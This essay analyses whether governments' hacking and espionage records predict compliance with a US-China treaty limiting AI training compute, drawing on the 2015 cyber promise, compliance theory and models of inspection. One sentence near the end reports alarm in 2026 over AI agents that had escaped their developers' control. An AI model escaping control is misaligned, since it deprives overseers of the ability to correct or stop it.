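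States' own positions differ even more. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations, so they are unlawful only if they amount to prohibited intervention or something worse. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer took a similar though more cautious view in 2020. France has said that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates French sovereignty, and in 2024 the African Union declared any unauthorised access to systems on another state's territory unlawful. Britain and the United States have large hacking agencies, which have more freedom under a narrow rule.

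Whether Russia's SolarWinds hack was illegal depends on whose interpretation of international law is used. Under the African Union's, Russia broke the law as soon as its officers entered a foreign network, but under Britain's it probably did not, because copying files is not coercion. China has defended a broad idea of sovereignty in cyberspace at the United Nations and relies on it when accusing the NSA, but Salt Typhoon was unlawful by the same standard.

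The ban on intervention has firmer support but covers less. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that intervention means coercing a state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. If China cut off American water supplies to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, that would be coercion, and it might also count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids. A hidden, unused foothold in a computer network is harder to classify. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a norm that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in violation of their legal obligations, but the norm is voluntary and doesn't clearly cover preparing to do such damage.

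In January 2026, much of Caracas lost power during a raid in which American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", and American officials later told the New York Times that a cyberattack had caused it. The cyberattack supported an armed raid on another country, so the UN Charter's ban on force applied. The US government described the raid as law enforcement, but most international lawyers outside the government rejected that argument.

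### Does the right to privacy protect foreigners?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. The United States, Britain and Russia have ratified it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The covenant protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States says a person must meet both conditions, which would leave a Bahamian at home in Nassau with no claim against the NSA. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says either condition is enough. It told the United States in 2014 that its surveillance should respect privacy both at home and abroad, but it cannot enforce this view. The American reading fits the wording more naturally, but it lets a government remotely spy on foreigners abroad in ways that would be unlawful against people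 on its own territory.

European courts have gone further. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the right to private communications protects foreigners abroad from German intelligence, and parliament rewrote the law the next year. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Britain owed privacy rights to two men living abroad, because its agencies would have intercepted and searched their messages on British territory. That reasoning covers GCHQ's cable taps, but it is less clear whether it covers hacking into a foreign phone company.

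The United States has given foreigners some protection from its surveillance without accepting a legal duty to do so. In 2014 Barack Obama ordered agencies to give foreigners' data some of the safeguards that Americans' data receives. The European Union's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring personal data across the Atlantic, partly because Europeans had too little protection from American surveillance. In 2022 Joe Biden created a review court to hear complaints from people in approved countries. Both acted by presidential order, which a later president can withdraw.

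### What changed after courts ruled against bulk collection

The US government based its phone records programme on a law that let it demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that all call records were relevant because some might later prove useful. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and held that Congress had never authorised the programme. It did not decide whether the programme also violated the Constitution.

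Less than a month later, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, under which phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular number or person. But in 2018 the agency began deleting three years of call records collected under this narrower system, because companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. It then shut the programme down.

Other collection continued under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the NSA gather foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including their exchanges with Americans. In 2022 the secret court that oversees this surveillance described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of the data. Congress tightened the rules for searches in 2024 but kept the programme and required more kinds of companies to cooperate.

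Britain also kept its power to collect communications in bulk. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the system Snowden exposed had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The judges accepted bulk interception in principle, but objected that a minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants, and that the agencies chose search terms with too little supervision. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016, adding approval by a judicial commissioner. Britain had lost a similar case in 2008, so it had some warning that its safeguards were inadequate.

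Russia resisted more openly. In 2015 the same court ruled against a system that let Russian security services access phone networks directly without showing the operators a warrant. Within days Russia passed a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare such rulings unenforceable, and in 2022 it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. China has never faced such a ruling. Its constitution protects private correspondence but lets the authorities inspect it for state security or criminal investigations, and no independent court reviews how they use that power.

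### Which cases broke a clear promise?

When a government hacks or spies, it may be acting where it has accepted no rule, taking advantage of a vague rule, or breaking a clear promise. Only breaking a clear promise is direct evidence that it would break a precise treaty. The table treats each disputed accusation as true.

| Conduct | Government | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of US personnel files | China | No accepted rule |
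| Password theft from AI experts, 2026 | China | No accepted rule |
| Breach of the CIA's analysis system with Artex, 2026 | China | No accepted rule |
| Hacking of a Chinese military research university | United States | No accepted rule |
| SolarWinds | Russia | Vague rule on sovereignty |
| Salt Typhoon | China | Vague rule on sovereignty |
| Recording calls in the Bahamas | United States | Vague rules on sovereignty and on privacy abroad |
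| Footholds in critical infrastructure | China and the United States | Vague rules on sovereignty and threats |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | United States | Broke its own statute |
| Bulk interception without adequate safeguards | Britain and Russia | Broke a human rights treaty |
| Spying on embassies or ambassadors | United States, Soviet Union and China | Broke the Vienna Convention |
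| Caracas blackout | United States | Broke the UN Charter, as part of the raid |

Some of these placements are debatable. Supporters of a strict sovereignty rule would move the cases in the first four rows down to the vague group. The British case is less clear than the embassy cases, because the European convention doesn't mention bulk interception and judges had to work out which safeguards it requires.

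Most of the hacking in the table falls in the first two groups. It shows that governments take what they can when the rules are weak, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a precise limit on training compute. The 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain is a closer test because it was specific.

The embassy cases are more worrying for an AI treaty. The Vienna Convention is clear, nearly universal and useful to every government that sends diplomats abroad, but host governments usually follow it only where others can see. They seldom send police into an embassy, but they secretly intercept its messages. A compute threshold for declaring training runs could fail in the same way, if each side declared only the runs its rival could detect.

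## Does a state that breaks rules on hacking also break treaties?

A state that breaks rules on hacking may still keep a treaty, since almost every government that can hack does so, including those that keep their arms agreements. The closest test is the promise the United States and China made to each other in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. China seems largely to have kept it for a year or two before breaking it, though it had already been cutting back on hacking when it made the promise.

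### The promise of September 2015

American officials had complained for years that Chinese state hackers were stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies, but they considered spying for national security acceptable (Burke 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). By August 2015 the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from the thefts. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the next month.

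On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help with investigations. The White House announcement did not define competitive advantage or provide for inspectors or penalties.

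Xi conceded more than Obama did. In remarks published by the USC US-China Institute, Obama said that the United States does not spy for commercial gain, so by his own account he had promised only to continue existing practice. Burke notes that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the distinction between commercial and security hacking. Two months later, G20 leaders adopted almost identical wording.

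### How far did Chinese hacking fall?

The American security company FireEye tried to measure the effect in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it counted 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's own investigations and products, so the company saw most where it had customers.

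The number of active intrusions the analysts recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). They counted an intrusion in every month it lasted. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but in the nine months after the promise it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016). An opinion article in The Hill quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of FireEye's competitor CrowdStrike, calling the drop "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years".

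These figures do not directly measure compliance, because FireEye counted intrusions of every kind and the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. In the remaining cases, it is hard to tell such theft from other intrusions. In the months after the promise, one group collected files about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out. Navigation software can guide a missile or a delivery van, and FireEye's analysts admitted that they could not classify such a theft without knowing who used the data.

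### What caused the fall?

The decline in Chinese economic espionage began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts the number of operations at more than 60 in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015. It concludes that the agreement "locked in" a trend already well under way.

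American pressure fits the dates better. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government, and the decline began soon afterwards. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it may explain why Xi made the promise. Kevin Mandia, who led FireEye, listed that threat among several causes of the decline, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

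China also had its own reasons to cut back on hacking. From early 2013 Xi pursued a campaign against corruption that covered officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends. An army hacker who took a fee to steal designs for a friendly company would have been an obvious target. Xi also brought military hacking under a new Strategic Support Force, but not until the last day of 2015, when most of the decline had already happened.

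The hackers may instead have got better at hiding. Burke mentions the argument that Xi endorsed the promise because it suited his plans for a quieter and more skilful hacking force. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods, and one group used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. This is weak evidence against concealment, because FireEye could still observe only the groups that had failed to hide.

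The most likely explanation is that indictments and Xi's reforms began the decline, and the promise then let Xi avoid sanctions by committing to something he was already partly doing. If so, the case shows that outside pressure can change a government's hacking, but it is much weaker evidence that a promise alone can.

### How the promise broke down

Some theft continued throughout. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three people connected to Boyusec, a Guangzhou security company, with hacking three firms. One allegedly stole satellite navigation designs from the American company Trimble in January 2016, less than four months after the promise. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, although researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

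In 2018 experts disagreed about whether China was still complying. The US Trade Representative concluded in March that China was still stealing commercial secrets by hacking. In July James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that "most people think it's holding", though a trade war could end it (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute then examined China's promises to the United States, Germany and Australia, using public reports and interviews with officials and security companies. It found China clearly or probably in breach of all three (Segal, *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*).

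That December the Justice Department made its most direct accusation, charging two Chinese men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to hack companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. Britain joined the accusation, and China denied it.

Burke offers two explanations for the breakdown besides bad faith from the start. Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. Or the promise may have failed because neither president said where commercial spying ended and security spying began. Much of the technology that China wanted had military uses, and the Trump administration began to describe economic strength as part of national security. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) likewise argues that the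 deal's ambiguities made it unclear what counted as non-compliance. By September 2026, any teeth the deal once had were "pretty much gone", according to the analyst Elly Rostoum, quoted in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026).

A compute threshold would avoid part of this problem. The 2015 promise depended on motive, which outsiders can rarely establish, while a threshold would depend only on whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A ban on stealing model weights would be more like the 2015 promise. Weights are trade secrets, so that promise already forbids China to copy an American laboratory's model to help a Chinese company. But a model that can write software for a bank can also find weaknesses in a military network, so Beijing could justify the theft on security grounds.

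### The UN's eleven norms

Two months before Xi's visit, experts from twenty states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should also help victims of attacks, protect supply chains, report software flaws responsibly and respect privacy.

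The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017. A White House official put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility for both. The blackout in Caracas in January 2026 suggests that the United States does not feel bound by the norm against attacking infrastructure either.

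The norm on territory has a slightly better record. Criminal gangs in Russia have long extorted money from foreign hospitals and businesses by locking their computers. In January 2022, after months of American requests, Russian police arrested members of one gang, REvil. Cooperation largely stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Russia evidently could help, and did so only while it wanted something from Washington.

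The UN has no inspectors to check whether states follow the cyber norms and no agreed procedure for deciding who carried out an attack. Governments report on their own conduct if they wish. In July 2025 states agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject, but gave it no power to investigate. Even if a state is proven to have attacked infrastructure, it can argue that the attack was legal, because the infrastructure norm applies only to damage that violates international law.

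No state accepted a legal duty to follow the norms on hacking, so breaches of them are weak evidence of how Russia or the United States would treat a treaty with inspections. They are better evidence of how states would treat the AI commitments of 2026, which also lack verification and penalties.

### The cybercrime convention

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a binding treaty on hacking, an idea Russia first promoted. The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and around seventy states signed it there, including China and Russia but not the United States. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

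Parties must make hacking a crime under their own laws and help each other collect electronic evidence. The duty to share evidence covers any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that a repressive government could use these powers to pursue critics abroad.

The convention targets criminals and does little to restrain intelligence agencies. It requires states to punish people who enter computer systems "without right", but a government can give its own officers that right under national law. If a Chinese intelligence officer broke into an American phone company, the United States could charge him, but China does not extradite its citizens and would be very unlikely to prosecute him for following orders. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives security services similar freedom.

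### Why would a government keep an agreement it could break?

Reciprocity is the simplest reason a state that breaks rules on hacking might still keep a treaty. Each side complies because its own breach would free the other to do the same. Police stay out of foreign embassies, for example, because their own government has diplomats abroad who need the same protection. But reciprocity works only if the other side notices the breach, and embassies still get bugged because bugging is hard to detect. For a limit on AI training, how quickly the breach is noticed also matters. A rival that discovers a forbidden training run after 90 days can still retaliate, but the cheating state will already have the model's weights.

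If a government gets a reputation for breaking its word, others may refuse to make new agreements with it, or may demand inspections and money in advance. How much this matters depends on how badly the government needs further agreements.

Domestic law and bureaucracy also make a treaty harder to break. Once a legislature writes it into law, companies risk prosecution if they ignore it, and ministries hire people to carry it out. Breaking the treaty then requires a deliberate decision and the silence of many people. A secret training run the size of Grok 4's would need chip suppliers, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Domestic institutions can stop a secret programme, but they can be slow to do so. A court ruled against the NSA's phone records programme and Congress ended it, but only after a contractor had revealed it.

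This protection is weaker in China, where no independent court could stop a training run the Communist Party wanted. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two systems differ here. But a Chinese laboratory that feared punishment from Beijing would have good reason to obey a limit Beijing supported.

### Are most breaches deliberate?

Abram Chayes, a former State Department legal adviser, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former senior Air Force official, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, governments negotiate for years and consent only to terms that suit them, and officials then find it easier to follow the rules than to reconsider every obligation from scratch. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous language, governments' limited control over what happens in their countries, and the time that large changes take.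 They thought clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help would usually do more good than sanctions.

The 2015 promise partly fits this view, since its wording was vague and Beijing may not have controlled everyone who hacked from China. FireEye's analysts doubted that the state directed all 72 groups equally, and described a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. An AI treaty could face the same problems. A Chinese province might support a laboratory that hid a training run from Beijing, or American and Chinese officials might disagree about whether post-training counts toward the threshold. A joint commission could settle such questions before either side accused the other of cheating.

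But the theory does not explain that bugging, because the rule is clear and a government can stop listening without technical help. The Chayeses thought states rarely break treaties on purpose, but in intelligence work they often do.

### Do states sign only what they would do anyway?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states keep most of their treaties but doubted that this proves much, because states choose which treaties to join. If governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them, compliance will be high even if the agreements change nothing.

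They therefore asked how deep an agreement is, meaning how much it changes what states do. Suppose the United States and China banned training runs above 10²⁸ operations while no laboratory planned to exceed 10²⁷. Both would comply, but the treaty would have no effect. If they lowered the limit to 10²⁶, laboratories would have to cancel projects, and each government would gain more from secretly letting one proceed. On this argument, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and a good record with shallow agreements is no reason to expect success with a deep one.

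Treaty data can make agreements look more effective than they are, because governments may sign agreements they would have followed anyway. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Political scientists have argued over one possible case, an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign goods and services. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that formally accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept it when they already met its conditions, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. Signing therefore seems able to change behaviour, but by less than we would estimate by simply counting the states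 that comply.

The 2015 promise looks like a shallow agreement, at least for the first year or two, because Chinese hacking was already falling. It became deeper once a trade war made American technology harder for China to buy, and evidence of cheating mounted then. A limit on AI training might also work well while neither country wanted to cross the threshold, and fail as soon as one did.

Selection is only part of the explanation, however. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) dispute the common belief that states sign only treaties they already plan to follow. The Soviet Union violated two major arms agreements of the 1970s, so it evidently signed terms it did not always want to keep. The agreements survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate others.

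### Does a reputation for hacking carry over?

Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has many reputations, and that a breach damages only some of them. Observers ask why the state broke an agreement, and they lower their trust in its other agreements that face the same pressures and that it values no more highly than the broken one. A government that misses an emissions target during a recession may well miss another expensive environmental target, but its military allies have little reason to doubt its commitments to them.

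A calculation with invented numbers shows why hacking in general should change few minds. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States would break a limit on training, and then learns that it hacks foreign networks. Suppose also that 95 percent of governments that would break such a limit hack, as do 90 percent of those that would keep it. The updated chance of a breach is:

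(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The official has learned almost nothing from the hacking, because governments that would cheat on a treaty and governments that would keep it both hack. A breach of a specific promise is more informative. If 60 percent of the governments that would cheat would also have broken a promise like the one made in 2015, compared with 30 percent of the others, the same calculation raises the chance that this government would cheat from 50 percent to 67 percent. That increase is a reason to demand better verification, but it is far from proof that a treaty would fail.

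How much China's breach of the 2015 promise matters also depends on what an AI treaty forbids. China carried out the earlier thefts to catch up with American technology, and it would have just as strong a reason to steal model weights. The same ministry would probably do the stealing and could deny it just as easily, so a promise not to steal weights deserves little trust. A promise to declare large training runs deserves somewhat more, because a secret run is harder to hide when it takes months and needs an enormous building full of chips. Being caught would also hurt China more, because the other side could abandon its own limits.

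During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms agreements while spying on each other. In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz went to Moscow to negotiate over missiles while the Soviet bugging of the new American embassy there was causing a scandal in Washington. In December the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and within four years it had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under American inspection. American submarines had tapped a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk in the 1970s, while the two governments were making their first agreements on nuclear arms.

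Moscow was also violating another arms treaty in 1987, and Russia later broke the missile treaty itself, so good behaviour in one case did not reliably predict good behaviour in another either. A government's overall character was a poor guide to whether it would comply. What it had to give up under a particular treaty and whether the other side could detect a breach mattered more.

### Can rivals with opposed aims agree at all?

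In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that conflicting aims are a more basic obstacle to arms control than cheating. The United States wants stability because the present order suits it, whereas China and Russia want to replace that order. He says they are building up their forces to do so and will not give up the means for the sake of stability. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when it is least needed. Britain and France, for example, would readily agree to limits with the United States, but the United States has no use for such an agreement. Trachtenberg supports talking to Russia and China but warns against turning the talks into negotiations.

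Egel and Vaynman reply that arms control has usually been a bargain between adversaries. They think states can negotiate without trusting each other to comply, as long as each believes that the other also sees some benefit. The 1987 treaty came out of a tense period, and the Soviet Union did not resolve American complaints about earlier violations until 1989. A more modest example is the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Under it, they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than a year after a brief armed conflict. Neither country inspects the other's sites, and the agreement is easy to keep, so Downs and his colleagues would call it shallow. But it has lasted through several crises between states that share very few aims.

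Trachtenberg's argument is therefore too broad as a general rule, but it is stronger against a cap on AI training. A cap tends to keep competitors in the order they were in when they signed. If China expects to overtake the United States, it has reason to refuse a cap, and if the United States is ahead, it will suspect that China wants time to catch up.

Two governments may refuse to discuss a limit even if both would gain from it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a leader who seems eager for a deal invites the other side to demand concessions on another issue, such as Ukraine. By the same logic, the more Washington values a hotline, the more clearly Beijing can show its resolve by not answering. That is one explanation for why China refused to take the Pentagon's call about the balloon in 2023.

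Weisiger adds that Cold War leaders took nuclear arms control seriously only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. AI has not yet had a comparable crisis. Lewis and colleagues describe growing alarm in September 2026 over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, but Trump was still dismissing calls to slow down. Kevin Allison, another contributor, correctly predicted that the summit would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks.

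In the same article, Emily Otto sees a possible basis for something more. She thinks either country would try frantically to stop an AI system that was improving itself and had begun to carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way. China could share that fear without accepting American leadership. But each government would have to fear losing control of its own systems more than being second to build them.

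## Why does inspecting a rival resemble spying on it?

Inspecting a rival resembles spying on it because much of what an inspector needs to see would also help an attacker. Counting the chips in a data centre shows whether its owner could carry out a forbidden training run, but also which building to bomb and which network to break into. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the main obstacle to limiting weapons. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let its rival look anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states rarely do this.

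### How much must each side be able to see?

They describe a game between two states, one of which can arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, the watching state either offers to settle their disputes or takes costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to work on a new weapon. Under a deal, it gives up the weapon in return for more generous offers. The deal ends if the watching state catches the arming state cheating.

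Suppose there are no inspectors and the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

d × [l + t × (1 − l)] × S ≥ −k + d × l × G

- *d* is the weight each side gives the future. At 0.95, a gain in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same gain now.
- *l* is the chance per period that secret arming succeeds.
- *t* is the chance per period that the watching state detects arming that has not yet succeeded.
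- *S* is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse.
- *k* is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- *G* is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with what it gets if its rival catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is a chance *l* of gaining *G* in the next period, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the deterrent. The watching state can offer a reward of at most *S* for compliance, because a larger one would leave it worse off than having no deal. A state that cheats loses the reward if the weapon works, because its rival then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and its rival detects it.

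This example uses the invented values d = 0.95, S = 2, k = 0.1 and G = 6. If *l* is 0.1, secret arming takes ten periods on average. The right-hand side is 0.47 and the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71*t*, so *t*, the chance of detection, must be at least about 0.16. If *l* is 0.3, arming takes a little over three periods on average. The right-hand side is then 1.61 and the left-hand side is 0.57 + 1.33*t*, so *t* must be at least about 0.78. Tripling the speed of arming makes the required chance of detection almost five times as high.

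The example holds *S* and *G* fixed for simplicity. In the full model both can change with *l*, because a state that can arm quickly may win more from its rival even without a deal. The example shows which way the requirement moves, but the size of the change could be very different in real cases.

Once *l* passes about 0.35 in this example, even certain detection is not enough, because the weapon is too likely to be finished before the other state responds. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that periods are so short that little arming can happen in each one, and the proofs in their online appendix depend on this assumption. A period is in effect the time the watching state needs to notice and react. If inspectors checked a data centre's records once a quarter, a 90-day training run could finish between visits. With weekly checks, they would have about a dozen chances to spot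 it.

Civilian work in a data centre looks much like forbidden work, which lowers *t* and makes the required level of detection harder to reach. A model that gave one country a decisive lead would make *G* very large, which would raise the required level. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, since one hidden bomb would matter less. By the same logic, a compute threshold close to what both countries have already reached would be easier to police than a ban on all large models.

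### How much can a state safely show?

If a state's own intelligence is good enough, as it was for the naval limits of the 1920s and for SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, nobody needs inspectors. Otherwise the watching state will ask for them. Inspectors raise *t*, but what they learn may also help their government in a war or an arms race. Without that second effect a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the arming state could open up until detection was likely enough. The second effect puts an upper limit on openness:

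1 + d × W − k + d × [l × N + (1 − l) × V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − d)

*W* is what the inspecting state would get by attacking after its inspectors had looked around. *N* is what the inspected state would get once armed, and *V* is what it would get without a deal. The left-hand side adds up the most each state could get by openly breaking the deal, the inspecting state by attacking and the inspected state by expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 is the value of the current period. The right-hand side is everything the two states can divide between them, so if the left-hand side is larger, at least one of them will prefer to break the deal.

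With d = 0.95, the total is 20. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would give the inspecting state 13 and the inspected state 5, destroying the 2 that a deal would save. Suppose also that *N* is 11, that the inspecting state's spies give it a detection chance of 0.1, and that each 0.1 that inspections add to that chance raises *W* by 0.1.

| | Slow arming (l = 0.1) | Fast arming (l = 0.3) |
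|---|---|---|
| Detection chance needed | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| What inspections at that level would add to *W* | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| The most they can safely add | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

When arming is fast, the inspections that would satisfy one state reveal more than twice what the other can afford to show. No level of openness works, and the two states go on competing although both would be better off with a deal. If the inspections leaked only a third as much, they would add about 0.23 to *W*, and a deal would become possible again. (Being open also makes a conflict worse for the inspected state, which raises the detection chance needed a little but changes none of these results.)

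American and Soviet negotiators managed something similar with the missile treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. The final treaty let American inspectors monitor a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the plant showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

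The trade-off is worst where a forbidden activity takes place in the same building as other secret work. A data centre that only trains chatbots would be fairly safe to open to inspectors, apart from its commercial secrets, but one that also sorts intercepted calls for the NSA would not. In a version of the model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal. Private companies own most of the large American data centres, which might make them easier to inspect, but that would not help if China's were too sensitive to open.

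### Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors when it had nothing to hide?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and tied relief from sanctions to disarmament. A UN commission called UNSCOM sent in inspectors, and Iraq obstructed them for years.

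The United States had good reason to insist on close inspections. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear work before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. The inspectors discovered these secrets only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Saddam had good reason to keep the inspectors out, because the United States was also trying to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the security service that both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or this service. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors'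 latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were still running. The lack of evidence did not reassure them, because Iraq had been good at hiding things in the past.

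Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because the United States invaded four months after UN inspectors returned in November 2002, even though they had entered presidential palaces and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraqi leaders had also come to believe that no concession would end the sanctions. If they were right, they had little to gain from openness even where it was safe.

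The case still shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal. If the NSA kept Chinese inspectors out of one of its data centres, officials in Beijing could not tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or an ordinary spying operation, because the agency's record would make both seem plausible.

### Three inspections or seven?

In a 1951 estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union took a harder position, which Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 1985, summarized as the view that attempts to verify military activities before disarmament were "tantamount to espionage".

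The two governments argued over inspections in talks on a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the talks for that agency, recalls that it was difficult to tell the two apart with the instruments of the time. A country might also muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

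For years, the United States usually asked in test ban talks for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace this number to a plan to check a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. The Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

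In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, thinking he was accepting an American proposal. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that Soviet officials had left two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

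Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, tried to address the fear of spying by offering to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage by inspectors on their way to a site, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections in February 1963, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. But in July Khrushchev refused to allow any. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspectors. Underground testing, which the treaty didn't ban, continued and became routine.

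The choice between three and seven inspections a year settled little. If 20 inspections would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 a year. If five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would have had about a 31 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have had about a 14 percent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they still could not have been certain of reaching a test. Daley likewise treats each figure as a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

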